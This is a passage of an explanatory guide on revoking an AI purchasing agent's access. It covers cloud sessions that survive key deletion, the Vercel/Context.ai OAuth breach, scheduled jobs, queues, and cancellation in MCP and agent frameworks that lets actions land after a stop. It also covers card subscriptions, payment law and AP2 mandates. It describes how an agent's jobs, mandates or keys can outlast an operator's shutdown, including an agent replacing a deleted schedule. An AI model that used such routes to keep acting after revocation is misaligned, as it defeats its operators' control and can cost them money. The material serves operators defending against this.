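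Cloud accounts also issue temporary credentials to programs. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS checks that the caller may use the role and then returns credentials that last an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the role's settings allow it. These credentials keep working even if the key used to request them is deleted. If the purchasing agent had used its cloud key at 11:50 to start a 12-hour session, deleting the key at 12:10 would have left the session open until 23:50.

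AWS checks the role's current permissions on each request made with such a session, which it does not do for a self-contained token. An operator can therefore restrict the session by reducing those permissions, without waiting for the credentials to expire. Operators usually add a rule that denies every session that began before a chosen time. The rule also interrupts legitimate programs that use the role, until they start new sessions. The agent can start a new session too, so the operator also has to delete the key or remove the agent's right to use the role.

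### Vercel and Context.ai

A 2026 case involved an OAuth grant to an AI tool by an employee of a company that was not the tool's customer. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's own *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let an employee give an outside program broad access to the company's Google Workspace, its system for mail and documents. Because Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, a list of Vercel's suppliers would presumably not have shown the connection.

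Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March and closed the environment and the office suite. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the closure and appeared to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel's incident notice (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which often hold API keys. Variables that customers had marked as sensitive had extra protection, and the notice lists only unmarked ones as compromised.

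Closing the AWS environment may have destroyed Context.ai's copies of the tokens, but it could not by itself cancel the grants, which were on record at Google. Neither company says when the attacker used the token or what kind it was, so it is unclear whether the closure came first. A refresh token seems likelier, since Google's access tokens usually expire after about an hour. The case shows what one forgotten grant can lead to, but it isn't evidence of a failed revocation.

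Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth app and urged Google Workspace administrators to check for it immediately. Administrators can use the identifier to find the app even if nobody remembers approving it. Hundreds of users in many organizations may have been affected. Revoking a grant stops new tokens, but it does not disable keys that an attacker has already read. Vercel told customers to replace those keys before deleting any project or account, because a stolen key could still give access to their production systems after the project was deleted.

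## Scheduled jobs, queued tasks and work already under way

An access token expires, but a scheduled job starts again the next night. The purchasing agent needed the operator's permission to set up its nightly price collection. Whether the job needs that permission again when it runs at 02:00 depends on what the scheduler stored.

A scheduled job consists of a time, a command and an identity to run as. The time is a rule such as "every day at 02:00". The command may start a script, call a web address or, in newer products, send a prompt to an AI model. The identity is the account or role whose permissions the command uses. Suspending the creator's account may stop a job that runs as its creator, but a job that runs as another account will continue even if the creator loses all access.

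The script can also contain its own credentials, as the purchasing agent's does. The job then needs the identity to start, but what it can do on other systems depends on those credentials.

### Four schedulers

Cron, the standard scheduler on Linux, runs each user's table of jobs with that user's permissions. Because cron doesn't log in with a password, locking the user's password usually leaves the jobs running. Deleting the account stops them, since cron then has no user to run them as. Administrators often put automated jobs under a shared account or the root account, which has full permissions, and a job that an agent installed there does not depend on the agent's own account.

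A CronJob is a scheduled job in Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines. At each scheduled time, the CronJob creates a job that runs as a service account, an identity meant for programs. Removing its creator's access changes neither the schedule nor the service account. An administrator can suspend a CronJob, but a run that has already started continues. Runs skipped during a suspension count as missed, and unless the CronJob has a starting deadline, Kubernetes may make up for them as soon as someone lifts the suspension.

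Amazon EventBridge Scheduler, the scheduling service in AWS, stores a role with each schedule. At the scheduled time, it takes on the role, gets fresh temporary credentials and calls its target, such as a script in the same cloud account. The agent needs its key only to create the schedule and assign the role to it, so deleting the key afterwards leaves both in place.

GitHub keeps a schedule in a file alongside a project's code and associates it with a user account, which it calls the actor. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the schedule keeps running after the actor is removed from an organization, as long as the actor's account is still active. In companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts, the schedule stops when the company's identity system deactivates the account.

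The rule seems to have changed. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a 2024 post on GitHub's forum, a team understood the documentation to say that a schedule would end when the person who last set it left the organization. An administrator who learned that rule may now remove someone and wrongly assume that their schedules have ended.

The actor can also change without anyone intending it. A colleague who changes a project's default branch, the main version of its code, becomes the actor for its schedules. Suspending the agent's account would then presumably not stop a schedule the agent had written. If GitHub has deactivated a schedule, a colleague who edits its timing reactivates it and becomes its actor. GitHub disables schedules after 60 days without activity, but only in public projects.

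| Scheduler | Identity the job runs as | When the creator loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Linux cron | The user whose table lists the job | Usually continues after a password lock; stops if the account is deleted |
| Kubernetes CronJob | A service account | Continues |
| Amazon EventBridge Scheduler | A role stored with the schedule | Continues |
| GitHub scheduled workflow | The actor's user account | Continues after removal from the organization; stops if the account is suspended or deleted |

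Owners often want scheduled jobs to keep running after the people who set them up leave. A firm's backups should not stop because an engineer resigned, which is what the team on GitHub's forum was worried about. Some build services fail a scheduled job when the person it runs as leaves, so they recommend using a machine account. That protects the backups, but it also lets an agent's leftover job keep running after every person involved has been removed. A firm could avoid both problems by tying each job to a permission with a named owner. It could then transfer the permission when someone resigns and withdraw it when cutting off an agent.

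### Scheduled prompts in AI products

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini let users schedule a prompt, such as a request to summarize new mail from suppliers every weekday at 08:00. The product stores the prompt as text, and the model works out the steps again at each run. The task normally runs under the user's account with the product and draws on the mailboxes, calendars and files the user has connected.

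ChatGPT and Gemini run scheduled prompts on their companies' servers, so the prompts still run when the user's computer is off. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its desktop agent, they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. The "routines" in Claude Code, however, run on Anthropic's servers. Taking away an employee's laptop could therefore stop a task that runs on the laptop, but not a routine.

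Disconnecting a mailbox cuts off a scheduled task's access to the mail, but the schedule is a separate record. The next run would presumably still start, fail to read the mail and continue with anything else it can reach, such as web search or a connected calendar. If the user reconnects the mailbox months later, the old task may regain access without anyone approving the task again.

It is unclear whether each company deletes a suspended user's scheduled tasks, pauses them until the user returns, or leaves them running where the user can no longer see them. A business can find out with a test account, by scheduling a prompt that sends a message to a second mailbox, suspending the account and checking whether the message arrives. Until it knows, it should delete scheduled tasks before suspending a user, because the user may be the only person who can see the list.

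### Triggers, queues and retries

Some jobs wait for an event instead of a time. The purchasing agent might register a webhook with the firm's online shop, so that the shop calls a web address whenever stock of an item falls below 100. The shop will make these calls for as long as the registration exists, and the script at that address acts with its own credentials. GitHub can likewise start a workflow when someone publishes a release, comments on a proposed change or sends a message from outside GitHub. An operator who searches for everything due to run tonight will miss these triggers because they have no next run time.

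A message queue holds work until a program, usually called a worker, is free to do it. The queue checks the agent's permission when it accepts the message, and the worker later acts with its own permissions. Amazon's queue service keeps messages for four days by default and for up to fourteen, so an order the agent queued can outlast all of the agent's access tokens. Once the agent's key is deleted, the agent can't add messages, but the ones already waiting remain.

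Retries can complete an action hours after it was first attempted. If a target fails to respond, EventBridge Scheduler by default keeps trying for up to 24 hours and 185 attempts. If the operator blocks the firm's ordering service at noon to contain the agent and restores it at 18:00, a request that failed all afternoon can then succeed.

The steps an operator must take depend on how far the work has got. Zhu and Wang point out that the operator can often simply discard a proposed task, but an accepted task may already be in a queue, and a running one may have passed credentials to other programs. A task about to finish may reach its commit point before the order to stop arrives.

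### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

A program can ask an MCP server to cancel an earlier request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server should then stop processing, free the resources involved and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of work. The program should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels. A program that follows these rules can therefore cancel an order without finding out whether the server placed it.

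Server software may not be able to enforce a cancellation either. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit does not forcibly end a tool's code. It gives the tool an object that shows whether the caller has cancelled, and a long-running tool has to keep checking it. The documentation also describes a case in which the calling program gets a cancellation error but the server still finishes the request.

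Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer work. The server answers a request with a task identifier, which the program uses to check progress. The original request is then over, so the program has to cancel the task separately. The server must acknowledge the cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may still show as "working" afterward and may end as "completed". The proposal behind the extension, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2663*, has the status "Final", so operators can treat this as the intended behavior.

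The extension allows a program to delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. During a revocation this is a mistake, because the operator needs the task's identifier to find out how the task ended. The operator also needs to collect identifiers before stopping the agent's process, which may hold the only list of its unfinished tasks. The extension recommends that programs save task identifiers to permanent storage, but some agents may not have done so.

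A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another, is similar. Zhu and Wang describe its cancellation as an attempt that may not stop the underlying work. Neither protocol could reasonably require every cancellation to succeed, because a server cannot guarantee that it will stop an email that has already left or a payment that another company is processing. An acknowledged cancellation is therefore not proof that the work has stopped. Proving that takes separate evidence from the services involved.

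### Work that other agents have picked up

Stopping an agent does not erase what other agents have already learned from it. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured this in a smart-home system. A planning agent produced a device schedule with one corrupted entry. A household assistant read the schedule, and the error spread through its memory into its later answers and its commands to a lamp. Another agent, which controlled other devices, never read the schedule.

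The researchers raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work. In the median run, seven wrong lamp commands had already gone through and thirteen more would follow, the first 7.6 seconds later. Blocking the faulty schedule at its source when the alert came prevented none of the thirteen, but blocking it before the assistant had read it prevented all wrong commands. Emptying a queue would have done little, since only 1 of the 76 preventable actions in their tests existed at the time of the alert. The others would come from work that had not yet run.

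Shutting off all the devices protected the lamp but also stopped the agent that had done nothing wrong. The researchers' system records which agent read what and blocks only actions influenced by the faulty data. After the alert, it let through no wrong lamp commands and allowed all ten of the other agent's commands. It requires every message and action to pass through a program it controls, and agents may not hold device credentials themselves.

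Zhan and colleagues studied faulty data, whereas a revoked agent's instructions may be accurate. The operator still faces a similar problem, because another agent that received a task before the revocation can carry it out with its own valid permissions.

### Six agent frameworks that kept working

Much of the software that runs agents comes from frameworks, which are code libraries with built-in controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting an agent's run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether these controls stop the agent's actions in six open-source frameworks.

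For the main tests, Khan, an independent researcher, wrote a minimal program for each control, with ordinary functions in place of an AI model's decisions. Each function logged a line when a real tool would have sent the email or taken the payment. The framework failed the cancellation test if the line appeared after the program that cancelled the run had received confirmation. Leaving out the model made the tests repeatable and ensured that any failure came from the framework.

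| Framework | Cancelled while a tool ran on a separate thread | Cancelled while a tool ran as asynchronous code | Time limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Action landed | Stopped | Action landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action landed | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action landed | Stopped | Action landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action landed | Stopped | Stopped, or the framework refused to set the limit |
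| CrewAI | Action landed | No result | Action landed before the error appeared |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Does not apply | Action landed | Action landed |

In all five Python frameworks, an action still took effect after cancellation if the tool ran on a separate thread, which executes alongside the main program. The framework stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks that had a result for them. Asynchronous code pauses whenever it has to wait for something, and a cancellation can end it at one of those pauses.

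LangGraph.js runs on Node, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Node represents unfinished work as a "promise", which other code cannot interrupt, so the action went ahead even though the framework had acknowledged the cancellation. Two agents with the same logic may therefore respond differently to the same stop button if they are written in different languages, and the operator is unlikely to know which response to expect.

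The frameworks differed more in how they handled time limits. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the limit and reported the timeout only once the action was complete. OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids a misleading timeout report.

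Temporal, an engine that many companies use to run long business processes, did not solve the problem by itself. An activity, Temporal's unit of work, stopped on cancellation if it regularly reported to the engine, because Temporal sends notice of a cancellation in its replies to those reports. An otherwise identical activity that sent no reports completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents this behavior and leaves it to the tool's author to make the activity send reports.

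Khan found a related fault in approvals. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, and in all five an action on a parallel branch went ahead during the pause. The person could then reject something that had already happened. This occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on three tasks that encourage parallel steps. Khan did not find this form of the fault in an outside benchmark's customer-service tasks, so ordinary work may rarely cause it.

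Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for such faults and found thirteen direct reports. Six concerned work repeated after a pause, five concerned parallel approvals, and two concerned cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph program did not stop when its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex program ran to the end after its run had been cancelled or timed out. The thirteen reports show that the faults occur outside Khan's tests, but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs went without a report and a user who believes that a cancelled action never happened has no reason to file one.

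The tests cover particular versions of six frameworks, and later releases may behave differently. Khan did not test closed services that run agents on a vendor's servers.

### Checking the permission at run time

A scheduled job can be designed to depend on the permission used to create it. The job stores a reference to the original grant instead of a copied key. At each run it requests a short-lived token from the issuer, which rejects the request if the operator has withdrawn the grant. The job then stays on the schedule but cannot do anything that requires the token.

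The scheduler or the service that carries out the action should make the check, because an agent that writes its own script can leave it out. If a job runs from 02:00 to 03:30 and checks only at the start, and the operator revokes the grant at 02:10, the job can keep acting for another 80 minutes. If the service checks before each change, the job can complete at most the change already under way, plus any that the service allows before the revocation reaches it. For the same reason, the publishing step in Santos-Grueiro's experiment had to recheck the approval at the moment of publication.

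Zhu and Wang used simulated services to test whether an already scheduled action would still go through after the operator withdrew permission. Each permission has a version number, which the issuer retires when the operator withdraws the permission. The action still went through in two runs that relied only on cancellation, and in one where the issuer retired the version number but the service did not check it. When the service also refused actions under the retired number, the action failed in both runs. It failed again after a restart and when an outdated process tried it. These few constructed cases demonstrate the logic but don't measure how often real services fail.

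If the issuer doesn't respond, the job has to stop or carry on without the check, as does a service that can't look up a token. Stopping is better for a job that only collects prices, since a missed night does little harm. A hospital might let a job that sends medication reminders carry on.

The check cannot prevent actions that need no permission. Anyone can load a supplier's public price page, so a job that only reads such pages has to be stopped on the system that runs it.

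### A gate outside the framework

Khan proposes a separate program, SoundGate, that makes the final decision on every action. Before a tool sends an email or changes a record, a short piece of code describes the action to the gate and waits. The gate first checks whether the operator has cancelled the run, then whether the same action has already gone through or a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it. Otherwise the gate releases it, and the tool then acts.

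The gate doesn't fix the framework's faults, but it reduces the damage they do. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but when it requests permission to act, the gate denies the request. Khan repeated the failed tests with the gate in place, and it blocked the late action in all six frameworks. The connecting code took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript.

The gate adds little delay. In twenty customer-service conversations from the outside benchmark, the agent made twenty changes, and the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, with a maximum of 3.3. The conversations typically took more than half a minute. The gate refused none of the changes, but twenty is too few to rule out occasional errors.

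SoundGate works only if nothing bypasses it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts as before, and the gate doesn't record what it does. Khan offers a program that searches the code for unconnected tools, but it misses tools that the code selects while running and tools inside other companies' libraries. A stronger method uses the operating system to block every network connection except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Tools that act by writing to shared files need further restrictions.

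Even when every tool is connected, the gate cannot recall an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to a bank. If the gate fails, all the agent's actions stop, because the connecting code does not proceed without a response from the gate. Khan both designed the gate and ran the tests, so an outside evaluation would give more reason to rely on it.

### The purchasing agent's nightly job

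Deleting the cloud key stopped the nightly job only because the script used a copy of that key. If the agent had created a schedule in EventBridge Scheduler with its own role, the scheduler would have used that role to collect the prices at 02:00 as usual, and the list of keys would not have shown why the job was still running.

The operator can find such a schedule in the cloud provider's log of administrative changes, which should show what the agent's key created. The operator has to revoke the key before deleting the schedule, because an agent that still has the key can replace the schedule. After deleting it, the operator looks for a run in progress and checks the queues for messages the job left behind. AWS keeps schedules separately for each region, so the operator may also need to search regions the firm doesn't normally use.

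SoundGate refuses further actions from a run that the operator has cancelled, but a nightly job ordinarily starts a new run each night, so cancelling Monday's run would not stop Tuesday's. The firm could give all the job's runs the same identifier, but it would then have to include the date in each action's description, or the gate would refuse Tuesday's upload as a repeat of Monday's.

Checking the original grant is simpler for this job. At 02:00 the scheduler looks up whether the operator's permission still holds and, because it ended at noon, doesn't start the script. The scheduler should also record the reason and notify the operator. A colleague who notices the missing prices would then see that the firm has withdrawn the job's permission, and would have to ask for a new one instead of pasting a fresh key into the script.

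## Subscriptions, direct debits and other payments authorized in advance

The purchasing agent's software subscription depends even less on the firm than the agent's nightly job does. The job runs in the firm's own cloud account, while the vendor holds the card details and charges the card every month. When the agent signed up, the firm gave the vendor a standing payment mandate, which is advance permission for someone else to take or make later payments.

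### Payments sent and payments taken

A payer can tell its own bank to send money on a regular schedule. British banks call this a standing order, and US banks offer it as recurring bill-pay. If the agent set one up through the firm's online banking, removing the agent's login does not cancel it. The operator can delete it from the bank's list of future payments without asking the payee.

With a subscription or a direct debit, the payee starts each payment. An archived guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *You have protections when it comes to automatic debit payments*, contrasts automatic debits with bill-pay, in which the customer gives the bank permission to send money. A customer who agrees to automatic debits gives the company permission to take it.

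A business can charge a customer's card varying amounts at any time if the customer agreed to that at sign-up, according to *Recurring card payments* (2025), a guide from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. An agent that accepts a vendor's terms may have agreed to this on the firm's behalf.

The bank cannot list these arrangements as completely as it can list standing orders. It can see which merchants have charged the card, but an annual subscription that the agent bought three weeks ago will have produced only one charge, which may look like an ordinary purchase. The operator may also have to look for sign-up emails.

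### How a subscription charges a card

A card subscription usually works like this:

1. The agent enters the firm's card details on the vendor's page and accepts the terms.
2. The vendor's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the first charge. The bank may ask the cardholder to confirm it.
3. The processor stores the card details, and the vendor records that the customer agreed to later charges. The card is now "on file".
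4. On each billing date, the vendor's software sends a new charge through the processor, marked as one that the merchant started under an earlier agreement.
5. The bank checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money or credit, and that nobody has blocked the payment. It then approves or declines.

The agent takes part only in setting up the payment. The monthly charge does not use the agent's API key, mailbox access or platform account, so the operator can revoke all three and the vendor will still collect the money. The vendor has done nothing wrong, since the customer agreed to pay and has not cancelled.

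The bank usually cannot tell that an agent signed up, or what the agent had permission to buy. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for the card networks, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. Merchants, banks and networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

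### When the replacement card arrives

Cancelling a card often fails to stop a subscription because Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover all run account updater services, which pass a replacement card's details to merchants that had the old card on file.

American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* reports that when a bank replaces a card, it sends the new number and expiry date to the updater service. Participating merchants ask the service for changes or subscribe to receive them in real time, and they usually have to update their records within a few days. The article adds that banks often enroll cardholders automatically. First State Bank, a US bank, tells customers that under Mastercard's service, merchants choose how often to check for new details, so a customer cannot predict when a given merchant will get the new number.

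Updaters keep payments running because most replaced cards have expired or gone missing, and their owners still want bills such as electricity paid. The service cannot distinguish a cardholder who lost a wallet from one who is trying to stop a merchant from charging them, unless the bank passes on that information.

American Banker reports that a handful of customers of Chase, a large US bank, complained of new unauthorized charges soon after the bank replaced their cards. Some had not yet received the new card. Other customers suggested that the bank should have withdrawn the old card from the updater first. The complaints come from Reddit and personal newsletters, and neither Visa nor Chase responded to the publication's request for comment, so it is unclear how often this happens.

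Visa lets banks stop a particular merchant from receiving updates for an account. This keeps the new card number from the merchant but, unlike a stop-payment order, doesn't prevent it from charging any working number it already has. An operator who asks a bank to "block the merchant" should find out whether the bank has stopped the updates or the payments.

Cardholders can often opt out of the updater through their bank, although American Banker found customers who said Bank of America did not support this for Visa cards. Opting out affects every merchant with the card on file, so the firm would have to give its new card number to each supplier it wants to keep paying. Replacing a shared API key causes the same inconvenience.

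### Between approval and collection

A card payment has two stages. The bank first approves and reserves an amount, and the merchant later submits the payment for collection. Many online shops don't submit it until they ship the goods. Approvals commonly last about a week for online purchases and can last longer for hotels and car rental, depending on the card network's rules.

Cancelling a card stops new approvals, but it doesn't withdraw an approval that a merchant is already relying on. Suppose the purchasing agent orders $600 of office chairs at 11:50 and the bank approves the shop's charge at once. The operator revokes the agent's access at noon and cancels the card at 13:00. On Thursday the shop ships the chairs and collects the $600. The bank will generally pay, because it approved the charge while the card was valid.

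The shop can release the reserved money if it agrees to cancel the order before shipping. The operator should therefore contact the shop soon and not assume that cancelling the card also cancels a pending payment. Pending payments usually appear in the bank's app, so the operator can check there first.

### Deadlines for stopping the next payment

The rules give payers a right to stop a payee, but the payer has to use it in time.

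In the United States, Regulation E covers automatic debits from consumers' bank accounts. Under *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, published online in the government's eCFR, a consumer can stop a scheduled debit by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. A phone call is enough, but the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days of the call. If the customer doesn't send it, the stop order lapses and the next month's debit can go through.

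The CFPB distinguishes stopping one payment from revoking the payee's authorization. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, a bank that learns the authorization is no longer valid must block all future payments of that debit from the payee, and may not wait for the payee to stop. If the payee resubmits a stopped debit, the bank must keep refusing it. The bank may also ask for a copy of the customer's letter revoking the authorization, so a customer who has only spoken to the bank should also write to the payee. Banks commonly charge a fee for a stop-payment order, according to the CFPB.

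In the UK, a customer can cancel a recurring card payment with the business or the card's bank by the end of the business day before the next payment is due. The bank must stop the payments when asked, and the FCA says the bank cannot insist that the customer contact the business first.

SEPA, the system for euro payments across more than 30 European countries, has two kinds of direct debit. Under the Core scheme, which consumers use, the payer can claim a refund of any debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. For a debit the payer never authorized, the limit is 13 months. The business-to-business scheme offers no refund for a debit that the firm authorized. European payment law also lets a payer withdraw a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due.

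A SEPA mandate can remain valid after the business relationship ends. The scheme's rules require the payee to cancel a mandate after 36 months without a collection, so a supplier that last took money two years ago may still hold a valid one.

UPI AutoPay lets customers in India approve recurring payments through the country's instant payment system. The customer approves a mandate once with a PIN, and most later debits of up to 15,000 rupees need no further approval. The Reserve Bank of India requires that customers be notified at least 24 hours before each debit and given a chance to opt out. Customers can also cancel a mandate in their payment app.

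| Payment | Latest time to stop the next one | Money back afterward |
|---|---|---|
| US automatic debit from a consumer's account | Three business days before | The consumer can dispute debits taken after revoking |
| UK recurring card payment | End of the business day before | The card's bank must refund charges taken after cancellation |
| SEPA Core direct debit | End of the business day before | Any debit for eight weeks; unauthorized ones for 13 months |
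| India's UPI AutoPay | After a notice sent at least 24 hours before | General rules on unauthorized payments |

To stop a payment due on a Monday, a US consumer has to act by the previous Wednesday, while a British or European payer can wait until Friday. A US consumer who revokes an agent's access on the Thursday has missed the deadline for Monday's debit, although the bank may still agree to stop it. Missing the deadline matters less under SEPA, because its refund right lets the payer get the money back without a dispute.

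Under Regulation E, the payee or the bank must give ten days' written notice when a debit will differ from the previous or agreed amount. If the agent signed up with its own email address, the payee's notice of a price rise may go to a mailbox that nobody has checked since the agent's access was revoked.

### Who bears the loss

In the UK, the FCA treats any charge taken after cancellation as unauthorized, and the bank must immediately refund it and any related fees. The bank may then recover the money from the merchant. In the US, a consumer can dispute a debit taken after revocation but has to tell the bank in time. According to American Banker, the deadline for credit cards is typically 60 days after the statement, and cardholders generally owe at most $50 for unauthorized use. Many banks waive this amount.

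These rules help a payer who has cancelled. If a firm overlooks a subscription, the next charge is an ordinary authorized payment, and the firm will probably have to pay it.

Regulation E also says that when a consumer gives someone a card or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A parent who lends a relative a debit card and later asks for it back, for example, bears the risk until the bank knows. A consumer who gives an agent a debit card and later revokes its access on the agent's platform could be in a similar position. It is unclear whether the rule covers software, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, but telling the bank is the safe course either way.

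It's also uncertain whether an agent can validly set up a US bank debit. The CFPB says only the consumer may authorize one, and a merchant may not do so on the consumer's behalf. It does not discuss software that the consumer has instructed. If the sign-up was invalid, the debits would be unauthorized from the start. That would help the consumer, but nobody would have validly agreed to pay for the vendor's goods or services.

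The firm in the example has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. British and European rules extend some protection to very small businesses, but banks can agree different terms with larger ones. An operator should read the firm's card agreement before relying on the refund rights above.

None of these rules cancels the contract. Both the FCA and the CFPB warn that a customer who stops the payments may still owe money. If the agent signed a one-year contract at $80 a month and the firm blocks the card with eight months left, the vendor may still claim $640. The firm has to give notice under the contract's terms or show that it was never bound by the contract.

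### Suppliers who still trust the agent

A debt can also arise without a card charge. If the purchasing agent emails another order at 12:05, while its mail token still works, the supplier recognizes the address and the kind of order and starts packing the goods.

When the buyer is a human employee, agency law covers this case. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) summarizes US case law, and courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority. Apparent authority is the power to bind the employer because an outsider reasonably believes, from something the employer said or did, that the agent may act for it. It ends when that belief is no longer reasonable. A supplier who has taken orders from the same buyer for two years, and hasn't heard that the buyer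 was dismissed, can usually hold the employer to an order the buyer sent shortly after being dismissed.

Whether section 3.11 applies to AI agents is not settled. A comment on another section of the same Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, which cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On a strict reading, the program has no actual or apparent authority of its own. The order could still bind the firm. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognizes contracts formed by automated programs even when no person reviewed them. The supplier could argue that an order from the firm's own mailbox is the firm's own act.

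That argument might leave the firm worse off than section 3.11 would, because if the law treats the agent's acts as the firm's own, the firm could not say that the agent had exceeded its authority. The firm might reply that the order was so unusual that the supplier should have asked about it. Courts have decided too few cases about autonomous agents to show which argument would win, and the answer may differ between states and countries.

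Under either theory, the operator should tell regular suppliers that the agent no longer places orders, since a supplier who knows this can't reasonably rely on a later order from it. Revoking a token doesn't notify suppliers. For a firm with hundreds of suppliers, it may be enough to start with those that ship on the basis of an email and to require a purchase-order number from the rest.

### Mandates signed for an agent

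A card on file gives the vendor permission to take money. Newer protocols, such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google announced in September 2025, let a user give the agent itself limited permission to spend. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and that a working group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop it further. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is away.

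Such a purchase starts with an "open" mandate. A user might ask for two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. A screen outside the AI model's control displays the limits, and the user's approval produces a signed file that the agent keeps. When the agent finds tickets, it creates a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase, signs it with its own key, and presents both mandates. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and limits before it releases a payment token.

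The open mandate must contain the agent's public key, and only someone with the matching private key can use the mandate to make a purchase. A thief who copies the mandate from a log therefore cannot spend with it, whereas API keys and card numbers lack this protection.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines several limits that a user can place on payments:

| Limit | What it controls |
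|---|---|
| Amount range | The most, and optionally the least, that one payment can be |
| Budget | The total across repeated payments |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, from on demand to once a year, with an optional maximum number of payments |
| Execution date | An optional earliest and latest date |
| Allowed payees | Which merchants can receive the money |
| Expiry | The time after which the mandate is no longer valid |

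A mandate's expiry is optional. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour, which suits a single purchase but not a subscription. The documentation's example of recurrence allows twelve monthly payments, so that mandate would have to stay valid for most of a year.

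Unlike a card on file, AP2 requires the agent to sign a new closed mandate each time it reuses an open one for a recurring payment. If the operator stops the agent and destroys every copy of its private key, no further payments can be made under that open mandate. The agent's platform normally controls the key, so the operator needs the platform to do this and confirm it.

The protocols give an operator less support for withdrawing the mandate itself. AP2's rules for checking a mandate cover its signatures, its link to the purchase and its limits, and refer to a separate draft for how to check a chain of signed mandates. They don't mention checking whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four errors that a merchant or payment company can return, and none of them means "revoked". Online shops can use AP2 together with the Universal Commerce Protocol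 (UCP), whose *AP2 Mandates Extension* has a more detailed list of errors. That list includes an error for an expired mandate but none for a revoked one.

Revocation is still possible despite the omission. AP2 mandates can carry any field from the credential format they are built on, including an optional one for looking up a credential's status. A wallet can also refuse to release a payment token for its own reasons. But one company's method may not work at another, and users can't assume that a given wallet has one.

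AP2 describes mandates as long-lived and recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage the active ones. It does not cover managing them through an outside wallet or similar surface. The operator should therefore save the list of mandates before stopping the agent, along with the identifiers of its unfinished tasks. Removing a mandate from the list may leave the signed file valid, so a copy of the file used with the key could still pass the checks.

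*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, treats a purchase signed by the agent as authorized by the user only if it is tied to the key named in a valid open mandate and stays within that mandate's limits. A purchase can meet this test even after the user has changed their mind, if that change was not recorded. The checks still limit the harm from an agent that has gone wrong, because it cannot pay a merchant outside the mandate's list or exceed its amount. However, they do not end the mandate early.

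*Mandato* (2026) describes a different design, in which the user signs a revocation and the system sends it to every checkpoint that approves the agent's actions. A checkpoint stops approving actions if its revocation data is older than a set limit. A withdrawn mandate could therefore remain usable for roughly that long at most, even at a checkpoint that had not received the revocation. AP2 is still in pre-release, so later versions may adopt something similar.

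### Caps, expiry dates and virtual cards

If an old mandate keeps working after revocation, its limits determine the largest possible loss. Let A be the most the agent can spend in one payment, n the number of payments left before the mandate ends, B the total budget and S the amount already spent. The most the agent can still spend is

min(n × A, B − S)

Suppose a mandate allows twelve monthly payments of up to $200 with a budget of $1,000, and the agent has spent $600 in four payments. The eight remaining payments could cost the firm $1,600 without the budget, but the budget limits the further loss to $400. If the mandate had no budget, expiry date or maximum number of payments, the possible loss would have no limit.

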